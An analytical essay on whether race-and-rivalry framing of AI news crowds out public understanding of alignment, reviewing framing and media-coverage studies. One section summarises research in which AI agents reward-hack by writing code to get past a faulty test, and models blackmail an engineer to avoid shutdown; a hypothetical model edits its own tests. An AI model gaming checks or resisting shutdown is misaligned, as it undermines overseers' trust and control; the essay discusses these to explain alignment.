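# Does strategy framing of AI news crowd out understanding of alignment?

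## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true?

Strategy framing presents news as a contest, covering who is ahead, what tactics the players use, and what they stand to gain. Researchers in political communication first described it in election coverage, where critics complained that voters heard a lot about the candidates' chances and little about their plans. Issue framing instead covers the problem itself, its causes, and the possible responses and their effects.

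Critics now make the same complaint about AI news. They say reporters dwell on races between companies and between nations, on valuations, and on the quarrels of a few rich men, and never explain the technology to the public. One version of the complaint concerns public understanding of alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations outside its training. Strategy framing crowds out this understanding if it leaves people with less of it than they would otherwise have.

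The claim is causal, and it concerns both newspapers and their readers. Most of the research that critics rely on is about elections.

### Frames, and how researchers spot them

Nisbet and Huge (2006), in *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate*, define a frame as a "central organizing idea or story line" that suggests what a controversy is about. People with different opinions can share a frame. Someone who thinks genetic engineers are playing God and someone who thinks we have a moral duty to feed the hungry with engineered crops are both using an ethics frame. Likewise, an official who wants his country to win the AI race and a columnist who wants every country to drop out of it are both using the race frame, which is the strategy frame applied to AI.

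Researchers have measured strategy framing in so many ways that their figures are hard to compare. *The framing of politics as strategy and game* (Aalberg, Strömbäck and de Vreese, 2011) reviews the literature and divides the frame in two. The game half covers who is winning or losing, standings in the polls, guesses about the outcome, and the language of sport and war. Its purest form is horse-race coverage, which reports the state of the contest. The strategy half covers motives, tactics, personal style and dealings with the press. Most scholars use "game frame" and "strategy frame" interchangeably for the whole. The division matters because Aalberg and colleagues found ample evidence that stories about politicians' motives feed cynicism, but little evidence that stories about polls do harm. AI news has plenty of both. An article on which laboratory leads a ranking belongs to the game half,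 and an article on a founder's underlying motives for suing his former partner belongs to the strategy half.

How often coders find the game frame depends on the rule they use. Under a presence rule, a story counts if it uses a word like "battle" or "fight" even once. Under a dominance rule, the coder decides which frame governs the whole story, mostly by how much space each frame gets, with extra weight for the headline and opening. A 2,000-word story that explains how testers caught an AI model cheating and mentions "the AI race" once is game-framed under the presence rule and issue-framed under the dominance rule.

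A story's topic is also easy to mistake for its frame. A company's valuation is business news, and a story about it becomes a strategy story when it treats the money as a move or a score in a contest. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026) gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, a figure a reporter could use simply to explain what investors expect the company to earn. The Inquirer's headline does use a strategy frame, because it presents the court case as a fight in which one side escaped a loss and neither came out "unscathed".

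Nisbet and Huge built this distinction into their coding scheme. Their market frame covers share prices, mergers, market share and global competitiveness, and they group it with the technical frames. Their strategy frame covers who is ahead in a political conflict and what tactics they are using. A coder who applied that scheme to AI might file an article on American and Chinese chip makers under "market". A coder following Aalberg and colleagues' instructions would check whether politicians, parties "or other actors" are winning or losing, and would code the same article under the game frame. Anyone who quotes a percentage for race coverage of AI should therefore say which codebook produced it.

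### From elections to laboratories

In the best-known count in the election literature, Thomas Patterson sampled front-page election stories in the New York Times and found that the game frame dominated fewer than half in 1960 and more than 80 percent in 1992. Other counts that Aalberg and colleagues cite alongside his show a high level of such coverage but no steady rise. In one, horse-race stories made up about 40 percent of the Times's election coverage between 1952 and 2000, with no linear increase.

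Scholars attribute strategy framing largely to journalists' working conditions. Campaigns became expert at managing the news, and reporters responded by exposing how they did it, which let them look independent without taking sides on policy. Strategy stories are also quicker to produce. A new poll provides a fresh story by the evening deadline, while analyzing a tax plan takes days and leaves little new to report a month later. AI reporters face similar incentives. They cover companies with large publicity departments, and benchmark rankings and funding rounds give them ready stories much as polls do.

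An early documented case of strategy framing moving into science news is the American dispute over embryonic stem cells. These cells can develop into many kinds of tissue, and obtaining them destroys a human embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush restricted federal money for the research. Nisbet and Huge report the results of an earlier study by Nisbet and colleagues, which examined nearly five hundred articles from that year in the New York Times and the Washington Post. Coders scored each frame 0 if absent, 1 if present and 2 if it led the article. Strategy and conflict averaged 1.02, ethics 0.62, scientific background 0.37 and new research findings 0.30.

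Coverage of genetically modified crops followed a different pattern. Nisbet and Huge coded 767 articles on them in the same two newspapers, from 1978 to 2004. The strategy frame averaged no more than 0.63 in any period, while background on policy and regulation averaged 1.0 or more in four periods out of six. So science news does not always shift toward strategy framing. Nisbet and Huge explain the framing by who covers the story. While regulators handle an issue, science and business writers report on it. Once Congress and the White House take it up, it passes to political reporters, whose expertise is in political strategy. Political reporters are also more numerous and get more space.

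The change of reporters that brought the strategy frame also brought most of the articles, which complicates the claim that the frame pushes explanation out. The Times and the Post ran only 76 articles on stem cell research in 2000, while the 2001 average of 0.37 implies that at least roughly 90 articles that year contained some scientific background. The two counts come from separate searches, so the comparison is rough. Still, a reader who wanted to know what a stem cell was probably had more to read in the year of the political fight than in the quiet year before it, even though a smaller share of the coverage may have been useful to her.

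Complaints about the coverage followed all the same. In the Center for American Progress' *Misreporting Stem Cell Research*, the journalist Chris Mooney described reporters seizing on a supposed scandal, that the Pentagon had dodged President Bush's limits on stem cell funding by paying for research in Sweden. But the Swedish cell lines qualified under those limits. At about the same time, the National Institutes of Health disclosed that only 23 cell lines might ever become available under the policy, though Bush had promised more than 60, and most of the press ignored it. Mooney thought reporters were put off because the number of cell lines is a technical matter. He was writing for a liberal think tank and against the administration's policy, and his account reflects that. But critics of AI news now make the same kind of argument, that reporters chase the conflict and miss the technical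 development that matters more.

### The complaint about AI

The clearest statement of the claim is *Jockeying for attention*, advice to reporters that Andy Lee Roth and Shealeigh Voitl published with the Reynolds Journalism Institute in October 2024. Roth is editor-at-large of Project Censored, an American organisation that monitors the news. They argue that emphasis on who is "winning the race" produces flawed assumptions about AI and draws attention away from "other vital questions". One of their examples is a Wall Street Journal article on how Apple fell behind in the "AI arms race". They recommend Jay Rosen's maxim for election coverage, "Not the odds, but the stakes." Rosen, a journalism professor at New York University, wants reporters to spend less effort on who will probably win and more on what would follow if they did.

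Roth and Voitl list safety among the neglected questions, along with jobs, the climate, bias and regulation. To support including it, they cite a remark from Time magazine that safety research is "taking a back seat" as competition grows, but that remark is about laboratories. Laboratories could neglect safety while newspapers reported the neglect in detail, and the reverse could happen too.

Roth (2026), in *Corporate Media Covers AI as a Contest of Elites*, applied the argument to coverage of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, who helped found the company in 2015, accused its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, of enriching themselves by betraying its mission. OpenAI replied that Musk was trying to hold back a competitor of his own AI company, xAI. Musk lost in May 2026 because he had sued too late. Roth collected 104 articles on the case from an archive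 of major American dailies. He found that reporters called Musk and Altman "titans" and described their personalities, their power struggles and the clothes they wore to court. One expert told the Washington Post to expect "the landing of the Hindenburg on the deck of the Titanic". The New York Times treated the verdict as a setback to Musk's hopes in the AI race. Roth says almost nobody asked how AI is shifting power in society. The one exception he gives is a Times report that quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, on the weakness of American regulation.

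Roth's collection is vivid but limited as evidence. He quotes from his 104 articles but doesn't count how many a coder would call strategy-framed. The event also lends itself to strategy framing, because a lawsuit is a contest and this one centred on motives. The arms race in the headline of KQED's *Are Elon Musk and OpenAI Fighting an AI Arms Race?* (2026) came from the courtroom, where the defence lawyers were portraying Musk as bent on dominating AI. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, had told Musk's lawyers on the opening day, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence." Court reporters can hardly be blamed for leaving out testimony that nobody gave. Roth fairly replies that the same newspapers kept writing that the case would shape the future of AI, so they might have spent a few paragraphs explaining how it would do so and whose future it would affect.

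A larger difficulty is that Roth's complaint is not really about alignment. He wants more coverage of concentrated corporate power, bias, data centres and their water use, and the chance for ordinary people to have a say. Karen Hao, a journalist and author cited in The New Republic's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman Are on the Same Side*, makes a similar point, that feuds among tech elites distract from the local fights that are frustrating those elites. A reporter could satisfy both critics with an article on who controls AI and never mention whether the systems do what their makers intend. The claim that strategy framing crowds out understanding of alignment has the same structure as their complaints, but it needs its own evidence.

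Roth's argument also depends almost entirely on applying findings about election coverage to AI news. He cites research showing that horse-race coverage of elections breeds distrust and leaves the public uninformed, then writes that "the same is true" of race frames in AI news. That may be true, but he offers no study of AI readers at that point, and the election research is more divided than he suggests. Some of the scholars whom Aalberg and colleagues review think that horse-race stories make politics more exciting and draw people in.

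### What the public might be missing

Developers train an AI model instead of writing its behaviour line by line. The model attempts a very large number of tasks, an automatic check or a human judge scores each attempt, and training adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score is a stand-in for what the developers want, and the tasks are a sample of what the model will meet in use. Alignment is hard partly because a model can learn to score well without doing what the developers want, and partly because good behaviour on the training tasks may not carry over to other situations.

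Reward hacking is when a system earns its score without doing the job. Sumer Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes experiments in which AI agents wrote code that had to pass several tests, one of them faulty. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail the faulty test, or report the test. A cheating agent wrote code to get past it, which the instructions forbade. Of agents working alone, 7 percent cheated. In teams, 33 percent cheated in the first round, before any agent could have seen a teammate's work. Vaid attributes the increase to a single line in the teams' instructions, under which any code that passed the tests the agents could see would count as accepted. Cheating then spread between teammates. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted.

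The other difficulty is getting good behaviour to carry over to new situations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had found that models across the industry sometimes did alarming things in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried several kinds of training against this. Training on cases that closely resembled the test raised the score on that test but did not help on separate audits. Training the model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, a quite different task, cut its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero. The researchers guess that the advice teaches ethical reasoning as well as the right answers.

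Someone who understood this could explain why a high score does not show that a system did what its makers wanted, and that a small change in the instructions may determine whether it does what they wanted or only scores well. She would also know that when a company trains away a fault on its own test, the fault may remain elsewhere, and that checking for it means testing the system in situations unlike its training. If she were told that a new model is "safer", she would ask which situations the testers had checked. She would not need to be afraid of AI or know which lab is ahead.

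### One event under two headlines

Suppose a fictional company, Corvane, postpones its new model by two months. Its testers have found that the model sometimes edits the tests that check its work. Retraining stopped this on those tests, but the model still edits unfamiliar ones. A competitor, Ostrel, will release its own model next week.

One newspaper prints:

> **Corvane stumbles, handing Ostrel the lead in AI race**

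Another prints:

> **Corvane's AI rewrote the tests meant to check it, and retraining only partly helped**

Both headlines are accurate. A reader of the first learns who gains, while a reader of the second learns what went wrong and how far the repair reached, which is most of what the last few paragraphs tried to explain. A third paper might print "Corvane shares fall 8% after delay", which is business news and could open either sort of article.

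The strategy version often goes a step further and replaces the reasons people give with motives. An analyst in the first newspaper might say that Corvane's caution is a show for regulators before it sells shares to the public. Scholl, Pingree and colleagues (2016), in *Here's What You'll Learn From This News Story*, treat this swap as the defining feature of strategy framing. For an experiment they wrote two passages on stem cells, matched in structure. In one, the two camps want to protect embryos or to cure disease. In the other, the same camps hold the same positions in order to score political points. (The first is what researchers call a value frame, a clash of principles. It is not an issue frame, and a good deal of the experimental work compares strategy framing with one or the other.)

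The first newspaper could still describe the edited tests in its sixth paragraph. The open question would then be whether any readers who came for the race coverage take in the explanation.

### Four steps, each of which can fail

For strategy framing to crowd out understanding of alignment, and for that to have the consequences critics fear, four things would have to be true:

1. Strategy framing is common in AI news.
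2. It displaces explanation of the alignment problem.
3. Readers learn less from a strategy-framed story than they would have learned from an issue-framed one.
4. Their trust and their views on policy change as a result.

Not every condition in the list has to hold, because either displacement or weaker learning could cause the same harm. If strategy stories replace explanatory ones, the public loses something even if readers absorb everything they read. The same is true if the explanation still appears lower in the story but readers skim past it. The crowding-out claim therefore requires the frame to be common and at least one of these two effects to occur.

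Counting articles can show how common the strategy frame is, but the count will be too high if coders treat every article about AI companies' money as a strategy story or if the sample includes only coverage of trials and product launches.

Displacement is harder to establish because it depends on what would have filled the space instead, which may be nothing or something equally unhelpful. Swain and Hobson (2015), in *Science Explanations in News Coverage of the First Stem Cell Controversy*, examined 343 stories published between 1994 and 2001 and found that two-thirds of the explanations in them were simple definitions. Longer and more prominent stories did not explain more, but stories in the science and health sections did, regardless of length or prominence. This suggests that explanation depends a good deal on what an editor thinks a section is for. It should warn critics of the race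 frame that removing the rivalry from a front-page article may only make the article shorter.

The argument that readers learn less from strategy-framed news goes back to Joseph Cappella and Kathleen Hall Jamieson, who held that a strategy frame predisposes people to notice and remember strategic information, so that they miss the substance even when it is there. This is plausible, but the effect can also go the other way. In an experiment by Veenstra, Sayre and colleagues (*Frames and Knowledge in Mixed Media*, 2008), students read a short framed passage and then watched a news video on the science of stem cells. Those who had read about political manoeuvring later corrected 68 percent of the questions they had earlier got wrong, against 56 percent for those who had read about a clash of values.

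Trust and policy views could change whether or not readers learn less. Cappella and Jamieson's "spiral of cynicism", in which strategy coverage teaches people to see self-interest behind everything public figures do, does not require anyone to know less. A reader might understand reward hacking and still decide, after years of stories about rivalry, that Corvane's warning about its own model is a sales pitch. She might be right in a particular case, so it is hard to say how much of her distrust counts as harm.

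## How much AI news is about competition, and how much explains safety?

The crowding-out claim depends on strategy framing being common in AI news. In advice to reporters carried by the Reynolds Journalism Institute, Roth and Voitl write that news reports "often" frame AI as a race, but they give no count. Counts by others vary widely. One team found a competition frame in 1.3 percent of AI articles from 2020, while another found that business was the main topic of about a third of its sample. On safety, a single research team has published figures of both 6.7 percent and 20 percent for the same months of news.

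The researchers disagree less than they seem to, because some counted business topics, some counted strategy frames, and others counted mentions of risk. An article about a laboratory that rushed out a faulty model to beat a competitor contains all three. Most researchers counted only one or two, which was reasonable given what they wanted to know.

Many of the counts are also old. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) shows, using a database of three American dailies, that coverage of AI surged in 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Five of the article collections described below end before ChatGPT appeared, and none extends to the wave of warnings about AI in September 2026.

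### Business news and race news

Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five newspapers (USA Today, the New York Times, the Los Angeles Times, the New York Post and the Washington Post) for the phrase "artificial intelligence" between January 2009 and September 2018. They found 2,485 articles and drew a sample of 399, matching each paper's and each year's share of the total. Because the New York Times had published 1,475 of the articles, the sample consists largely of Times articles. Three graduate students coded the sample. Business and the economy was the main topic of a little over a third of the articles, science and technology of just under a quarter, and politics and policy of 12 percent. Business came up in 66 percent.

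These numbers don't show that AI news is about competition, because Chuan and colleagues had no code for who was ahead. For framing, they coded whether an article dealt with individuals or society, and whether it covered a single event or a broader development. A story about a hospital buying diagnostic software and a story about Google overtaking Amazon both count as business. Their most suggestive figure for the race frame may be the share of articles that touched on politics, which rose from 22 percent in 2016 to 37 percent in 2018. If Nisbet and Huge are right that strategy framing arrives when political reporters take over a scientific subject, AI coverage was heading toward it in those years.

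Category names can also lead readers to mistake a topic for a frame. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) read 1,189 articles that Danish media published in 2025 and kept the 498 that linked AI to a Danish company. The largest category, with 33 percent, was "Strategy and positioning", which covers the topic of companies' plans, investments and market position. Some of its articles would also count as strategy-framed. For example, one headline reported that Danish companies rank at the top in using AI, while another reported only a company's plan, saying that a firm in Aarhus was betting on "real-world AI". The published shares do not separate the two kinds.

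The share also depends heavily on the type of publication. "Strategy and positioning" accounted for 47 percent of articles in regional media and 23 percent in national news media, where employees (21 percent) and regulation (18 percent) got nearly as much attention. The Danish study had no separate category for safety. Its figures are also of little use for measuring coverage of rivalry between the big laboratories, because its three authors, all journalists, aimed to exclude articles on AI in the United States and China.

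A larger and equally recent collection has a similar limitation. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* analyzes 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, using software to group them into five themes by the words they share. Two of the themes are about money, one covering stocks and investment and the other market growth and forecasts. But sorting by theme doesn't separate a headline about competition, such as Nvidia pulling ahead, from one that only predicts the size of the AI market in 2030.

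### Counting the race itself

The largest direct count of the race frame comes from *Contending Frames* (2021), by Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They searched 7.9 million articles that 325 American news sources published between 2012 and 2020, and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They then looked for four frames: AI as a competition, as a source of killer robots, as the end of work, and as an economic gold rush. An article counted as using the Competition frame if "AI" appeared within twenty characters, or about three words, of terms such as "arms race", "battle", "rivalry" or "strategic advantage".

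The Competition frame appeared 1,702 times, more than twice as often as any other frame. In 2020 it appeared 728 times, in 1.3 percent of that year's AI articles. A little over half of the 3,207 articles that used any of the four frames used Competition, but more than 97 percent of all articles that mentioned AI used none of them. The same data can therefore support the claim that competition is the leading frame in AI news or the claim that it is almost absent. Imbrie and colleagues explain that many of the articles that used none of the frames were plain financial reporting or described a company's activities without commenting on AI.

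The right base for the crowding-out claim lies somewhere between the two. Readers don't expect a quarterly earnings notice to explain AI, so including thousands of these notices makes the race frame look rarer than it is for someone reading about AI. Leaving out every article without one of the four chosen frames makes the race frame look more common than it is, because that would probably also exclude an article explaining how a language model works.

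The keyword rule errs in both directions. It would miss an article about how Google fell behind OpenAI if none of the listed terms appeared beside "AI", and it would count a press release promising retailers a "strategic advantage from AI". The second problem is substantial, because three services that distribute companies' press releases, PR Newswire, PRWeb and Business Wire, supplied 509 of the 1,702 uses of the frame, or 30 percent. PR Newswire alone supplied 380. The New York Times supplied 105 in nine years, roughly one a month.

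Some studies don't measure competition separately. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker (2025), in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, studied one quality newspaper and one tabloid in each of four countries (Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States) from November 2020 to November 2022. Their "economic consequences" frame covers growth, productivity and job losses, as well as a country's fear of lagging behind in AI. Eleven trained coders used it for 13.1 percent of the frames they recorded, but the share that concerns competition between countries is unknown. Vicsek and colleagues recorded 40 variables for each article but report no measure of competition.

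### How often the news mentions risk

Older AI news leaned positive, but only slightly, and less than its critics' accounts might suggest. Chuan and colleagues found at least one benefit in 53 percent of their articles and at least one risk in 48 percent. In *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, Nguyen and Hekman (2022) used software to search 3,098 articles from the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo, published between 2010 and 2021, for the vocabulary of four kinds of data risk. They found that coverage grew more critical over time.

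Vicsek and colleagues examined 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal from July 2021 to June 2022. Benefits outweighed costs in 46 percent of the articles, and costs outweighed benefits in 37 percent. The balance varied by newspaper, with 58 percent of Wall Street Journal articles leaning toward benefits and 50 percent of Washington Post articles leaning toward costs. Only five articles mentioned massive job losses, and a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence.

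The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises an analysis of AI coverage in the New York Times, the Dutch daily De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, which includes ChatGPT's first months. The researchers found the coverage more critical than people had assumed. Lee and Park (2026) report in *Framing Generative AI* that the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal most often discussed generative AI's effects on society and the economy.

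Piper and Pearman (2026), in *The Many Morals of AI*, provide the strongest evidence against the view that the press is complacent about AI. They collected 8,924 articles in which AI was a central topic, published between January 2022 and September 2024 by twelve English-language outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East. They had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, state the moral of each story in a sentence and reduce it to a few keywords. "Skepticism", "risk", "exploitation" and "greed" were typical keywords for the North American articles, while "progress", "collaboration" and "competitiveness" were more typical of the rest. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than the others to carry a cautionary moral.

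Much of that gap has little to do with AI. Piper and Pearman compared these articles with 4,000 from the same outlets that were not mainly about AI, and found that the North American ones were gloomier on both counts. Their statistical model put the chance that a North American article was negative at 33 percent if it was about AI and at 41 percent if it wasn't. Once they adjusted for how negative each article was, the gap in cautionary morals shrank to 5.0 points. I.e. the newspapers are cautious about AI partly because they are cautious about most things. (The 41 percent is shakier than it looks. The prompts they published ask how a story portrays AI, which is an odd question to put about a story on something else.)

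This means that North American readers have had plenty of warnings, but not necessarily about alignment. The cautionary keywords include "privacy", "fairness", "trust" and "transparency", so an article on biased hiring software would count as cautionary. A cautionary moral also doesn't show that the reporter avoided the strategy frame, since a story about two billionaires suing each other could easily yield the moral "greed".

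Measuring coverage of alignment requires separating AI risks by type, which two papers by the same team do. The larger, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), covers 42,853 articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 by news sites in 27 countries. GPT-4o picked out the articles that described some effect of AI, summarised each reported harm in one sentence, and sorted the harms into categories. In North America, 50.9 percent of the articles reported a societal risk, such as job losses or election fakery, and 32.9 percent reported a risk to legal rights. Existential risks, which include human extinction, loss of control and AI acting against human interests, appeared in 6.7 percent.

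These are percentages of the articles that reported a harm, which worldwide numbered 16,312 of the 42,853 collected. The worldwide share for existential risk, 7.2 percent, is therefore about 1,180 articles, or under 3 percent of the collection. The collection is itself broad, because the search terms included "virtual reality" and "weapons system". The 50.9 and 6.7 percent figures don't measure how much space each topic received, because an article can report several harms. The North American shares add up to more than 100 percent for the same reason.

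*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) gives a very different impression. It applied a similar procedure to six countries over the same period but sorted the harms by a different list, which the MIT AI Risk Repository compiled from 56 earlier ones. It placed 20.0 percent of the American articles under "AI system safety, failures & limitations". That category is much wider than existential risk. It includes articles about AI that could wipe out humanity, which right-leaning outlets favoured, and articles about chatbots whose safeguards break easily, which left-leaning outlets favoured. Stories about a model that cheats on its tests or is bad at arithmetic would also fit.

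### Naming a danger and explaining it

Compare two sentences that a newspaper might print:

> Some researchers fear that AI could one day escape human control.

> The model had learned to alter the tests that check its work, and retraining stopped this only on the tests used in the retraining.

Naming a danger is different from explaining even a small part of why it is hard to remove, but nearly all the figures above treat the two alike or count only the first. In the procedure that Allaham and colleagues used, GPT-4o summarizes each harm in one sentence before it classifies anything, so the difference is lost early. Five paragraphs on how a model came to deceive its testers and a passing remark that AI can deceive people might both be reduced to a single line.

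Only Chuan and colleagues, among the researchers covered here, tried to score how specifically articles described the risks they raised. On their three-point scale, misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and technical shortcomings scored highest, and each scored above every benefit. Threats to human existence, "runaway" technology and unforeseeable risks scored low. Newspapers therefore described the dangers closest to alignment most vaguely.

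I'd be careful about reading much into high scores on that scale. Chuan and colleagues also write that most articles that raised ethical questions did so only in the headline, the opening or the closing paragraph, without discussing them in any detail. Ethics still scored high, so a high score evidently did not require much. An article can also be specific without explaining safety. It could describe a robot uprising in detail and get full marks without explaining why a trained system might pursue the wrong goal.

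Vicsek and colleagues quote a clear example of the vague kind from the 2021–22 sample, a Washington Post column suggesting that "we might finally have spawned something we cannot govern". Readers learned that the columnist was uneasy, but not how such a thing could come about or how anyone would notice it.

If any articles in that sample explained alignment, they were probably among the 53 percent that mentioned technical shortcomings, since only 9 percent mentioned unforeseen or runaway risks. But "shortcomings" mostly means that AI does less than its makers promised. The New York Times, for example, called current systems "clunky and erratic". A misaligned system may instead be perfectly competent at a task nobody meant to give it. A reporter can cover clunky systems for years without ever getting to misaligned ones, although clunky systems are a good place to start explaining misalignment,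 since in both cases the system does not do what someone wanted.

### What changes when software does the reading

Zai and colleagues had people and software analyse the same articles. The human coders started with 2,594 articles and dropped about a thousand that mentioned AI without telling any story about it. In the rest, they recorded who was speaking for each frame. The software looked for names that were the grammatical subject of a sentence, and separately sorted the articles' vocabulary into 100 topics. Two of the researchers matched each topic to a frame by looking at its fifteen most characteristic words.

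Human coders attributed 3.2 percent of the voices in the debate to politicians, while software attributed 32.8 percent to them. The software counted people who merely appeared in the news as if they were speaking about AI. It also missed the journalists, who do most of the framing (62.6 percent by the human count) but rarely name themselves.

Human readers and the software also differed on frames. The readers found that 16 percent of frames concerned scientific and technical uncertainty, meaning what researchers don't yet understand about AI and where it falls short, while the software estimated 8.3 percent. For economic consequences, the readers found 13.1 percent and the software 16.7. A likely reason is that economic news has its own vocabulary, such as "firm", "investor" and "boom", which Zai and colleagues list as typical words of one economic topic. An explanation of why nobody can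 say how a model reached its answer uses ordinary words in a particular order, and a program that ignores order will struggle to spot it. This kind of automated count is therefore likely to make AI news look more commercial and less explanatory than a human reader would find it.

Language models read sentences in order, which avoids that problem but introduces others. When Allaham and colleagues checked GPT-4o against 1,060 harms that two of them had labelled by hand, it found 36 of the 38 existential risks. It also gave that label to about a dozen other statements, overcounting by roughly a quarter. It recognised about 5 percent of the 97 statements that the humans judged to describe no harm. The published prompt also gives the wrong definition of existential threats, one about unequal access to AI that nearly repeats the definition of ethical risks. Fortunately, GPT-4o seems to have relied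 on the category's name instead.

Because of the same check, the 6.7 percent leaves out a good part of the news about AI safety, though it is the figure people are most likely to quote as that share. Allaham and colleagues kept only the categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70 percent of what the humans had found. They dropped "System and operational risks" because GPT-4o found only 49 percent. That category included malfunctions and dangers to safety, where a model that tampers with its tests would most naturally go. The hand-labelled sample had 37 harms of those two kinds, almost exactly as many as existential risks.

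Human coders are not fully reliable either. In a first trial on ten articles, the three Danish journalists all agreed on the main category only half the time and on the tone a quarter of the time. They did better on a second trial after merging some categories and simplifying the tone scale, but it used the same ten articles, which they had already discussed. Sometimes there may be no single right answer, because a story can have more than one moral. The two models that Piper and Pearman used produced rankings of moral keywords that overlapped only modestly (0.32 for the top ten, on a scale from 0 to 1), yet human raters judged 96 percent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 percent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant to their articles.

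### The count that nobody seems to have made

Testing whether race stories explain safety less well would require coding the same articles for both strategy framing and the quality of their safety explanations. A search found no study that does this, though one may exist. The field is young, and *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), an analysis of how people talk about AI, describes large-scale research on that talk as "relatively small".

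The existing studies can't simply be combined to fill the gap. The table gives a best guess at what each codebook would record for the imaginary article from the previous section, "Corvane stumbles, handing Ostrel the lead in AI race", if its sixth paragraph explained how Corvane's model edited its own tests.

| Study | News | Coding | The rivalry | The edited tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | 5 US newspapers, 2009–2018 | People | Business topic | A shortcoming, rated for specificity |
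| Imbrie and colleagues | 325 US sources, 2012–2020 | Keywords | Competition, if a listed term stands beside "AI" | Nothing |
| Zai and colleagues | 8 newspapers, 4 countries, 2020–2022 | People and software | Economic consequences | Technical uncertainty |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 3 US dailies, 2021–2022 | People | Nothing | A shortcoming |
| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | News sites, 2022–2024 | GPT-4o | Nothing | Probably a category they dropped |
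| Allaham and colleagues, 6 countries | News sites, 2022–2024 | GPT-4o | Nothing | System safety and failures |
| Piper and Pearman | 12 outlets, 4 regions, 2022–2024 | Two language models | Perhaps a keyword such as "greed" | Perhaps "accountability" |
| Vestergaard and colleagues | Danish media, 2025 | People | Strategy and positioning, if Corvane were Danish | Nothing, since each article gets one category |

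None of these would show that the article was mainly about rivalry and also contained a decent explanation. The studies do support the narrower conclusions that business was the most common main topic of AI coverage in American newspapers up to 2018, that explicit race language beside the word "AI" was rare up to 2020, and that mentions of some kind of risk have been common throughout. It is unknown whether the strategy frame now dominates AI news, as Patterson found it came to dominate election news.

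The closest thing to a joint count is a table by Chuan and colleagues that shows how often articles on different main topics mentioned risks and benefits. Of the 143 articles mainly about business, 46 (32 percent) mentioned a risk, compared with 142 of the 256 articles (55 percent) on other subjects. We would expect a large difference like this if commercial news pushed out coverage of safety. But only some business news is strategy-framed, the table counts mentions of any risk, including lost jobs and leaked data, and the data end in 2018. Business stories may also mention fewer risks simply because a story about a merger gives a reporter less reason to discuss them.

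A proper count would not need a huge sample. Chuan and colleagues used 399 articles and three students. Coders could sample articles from 2025 and 2026, identify each article's main frame, and then check separately whether it explains what the alignment problem is, how it showed up in a test, what the developers tried and how well that worked. The sample would have to include the science and technology pages as well as front pages, because newspapers do most of their explaining there if Swain and Hobson's findings on stem cells carry over to AI.

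## Does attention to rivalry take attention away from safety?

Counting race stories and safety explanations, however carefully, can't show what newspapers would have printed without the rivalry. Two models of how news works lead to opposite answers. In the fixed model, news space and public attention are fixed, so a story about Ostrel overtaking Corvane replaces another story. In the expanding model, a dramatic contest leads editors to run more AI news overall and draws in people who would otherwise have ignored the subject, some of whom go on to read about safety.

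### A news pie of fixed size

Zhu's (1992) *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* is the classic statement of the fixed model. It is about agenda-setting, the process by which heavy coverage of an issue makes the public think it important. An American network newscast ran about 22 minutes and held 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of the New York Times held about eight. Cable channels and newsletters had added outlets, but Zhu doubted that audiences could follow more as a result. Even when surveys let people name as many important problems as they like, they name four or five at most, on average.

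He turned this into an equation for the weekly change in the share of the public that is concerned about an issue:

ΔP = b·Σ(M × Q) − c·Σ(N × P)

P is the share of people concerned about the issue and M is the number of stories about it. Q and N are the same quantities for a rival issue. All four come from the week before, and the sums run over the rival issues. The first term is recruitment, in which coverage of the issue draws in people who were concerned about a rival. The second is defection, in which coverage of the rivals draws people away from the issue. The strength of these two effects is set by b and c. The equation has no term for people who weren't concerned about anything before, so anyone newly concerned about the issue has to come from a rival.

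Zhu tested whether issues take public concern from each other, using the federal budget deficit, the Persian Gulf conflict and the recession over 48 weeks in 1990 and 1991. For each week he compared poll results with the number of stories on the front page of the New York Times and the three networks' evening news. The deficit took concern from the war during the government shutdown of October 1990, and the war took concern from the deficit after Iraq invaded Kuwait and again as the allied forces built up. But news about either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters kept speculating about how both would affect the economy.

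Zhu counted four of the six relations as competitive and called competition the predominant norm. That is generous, since two of the four were not statistically significant and his theory had called for significant ones. More importantly for AI news, he tested what the public worried about and assumed that the space for news was fixed. His results don't show that war stories displaced deficit stories. His three issues made up 30 percent of the coverage, so war stories could also have displaced stories on other topics.

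Later research supports the idea that issues compete for public concern. Peng and Zhu (2022), in *Competition, Cooperation, and Coexistence*, analysed Gallup polls from 1958 to 2020 and found the American public's agenda "essentially competitive", with no change in the balance over that period. But Gallup asked people for the most important problem facing the country, and that question creates some of the competition Peng and Zhu found.

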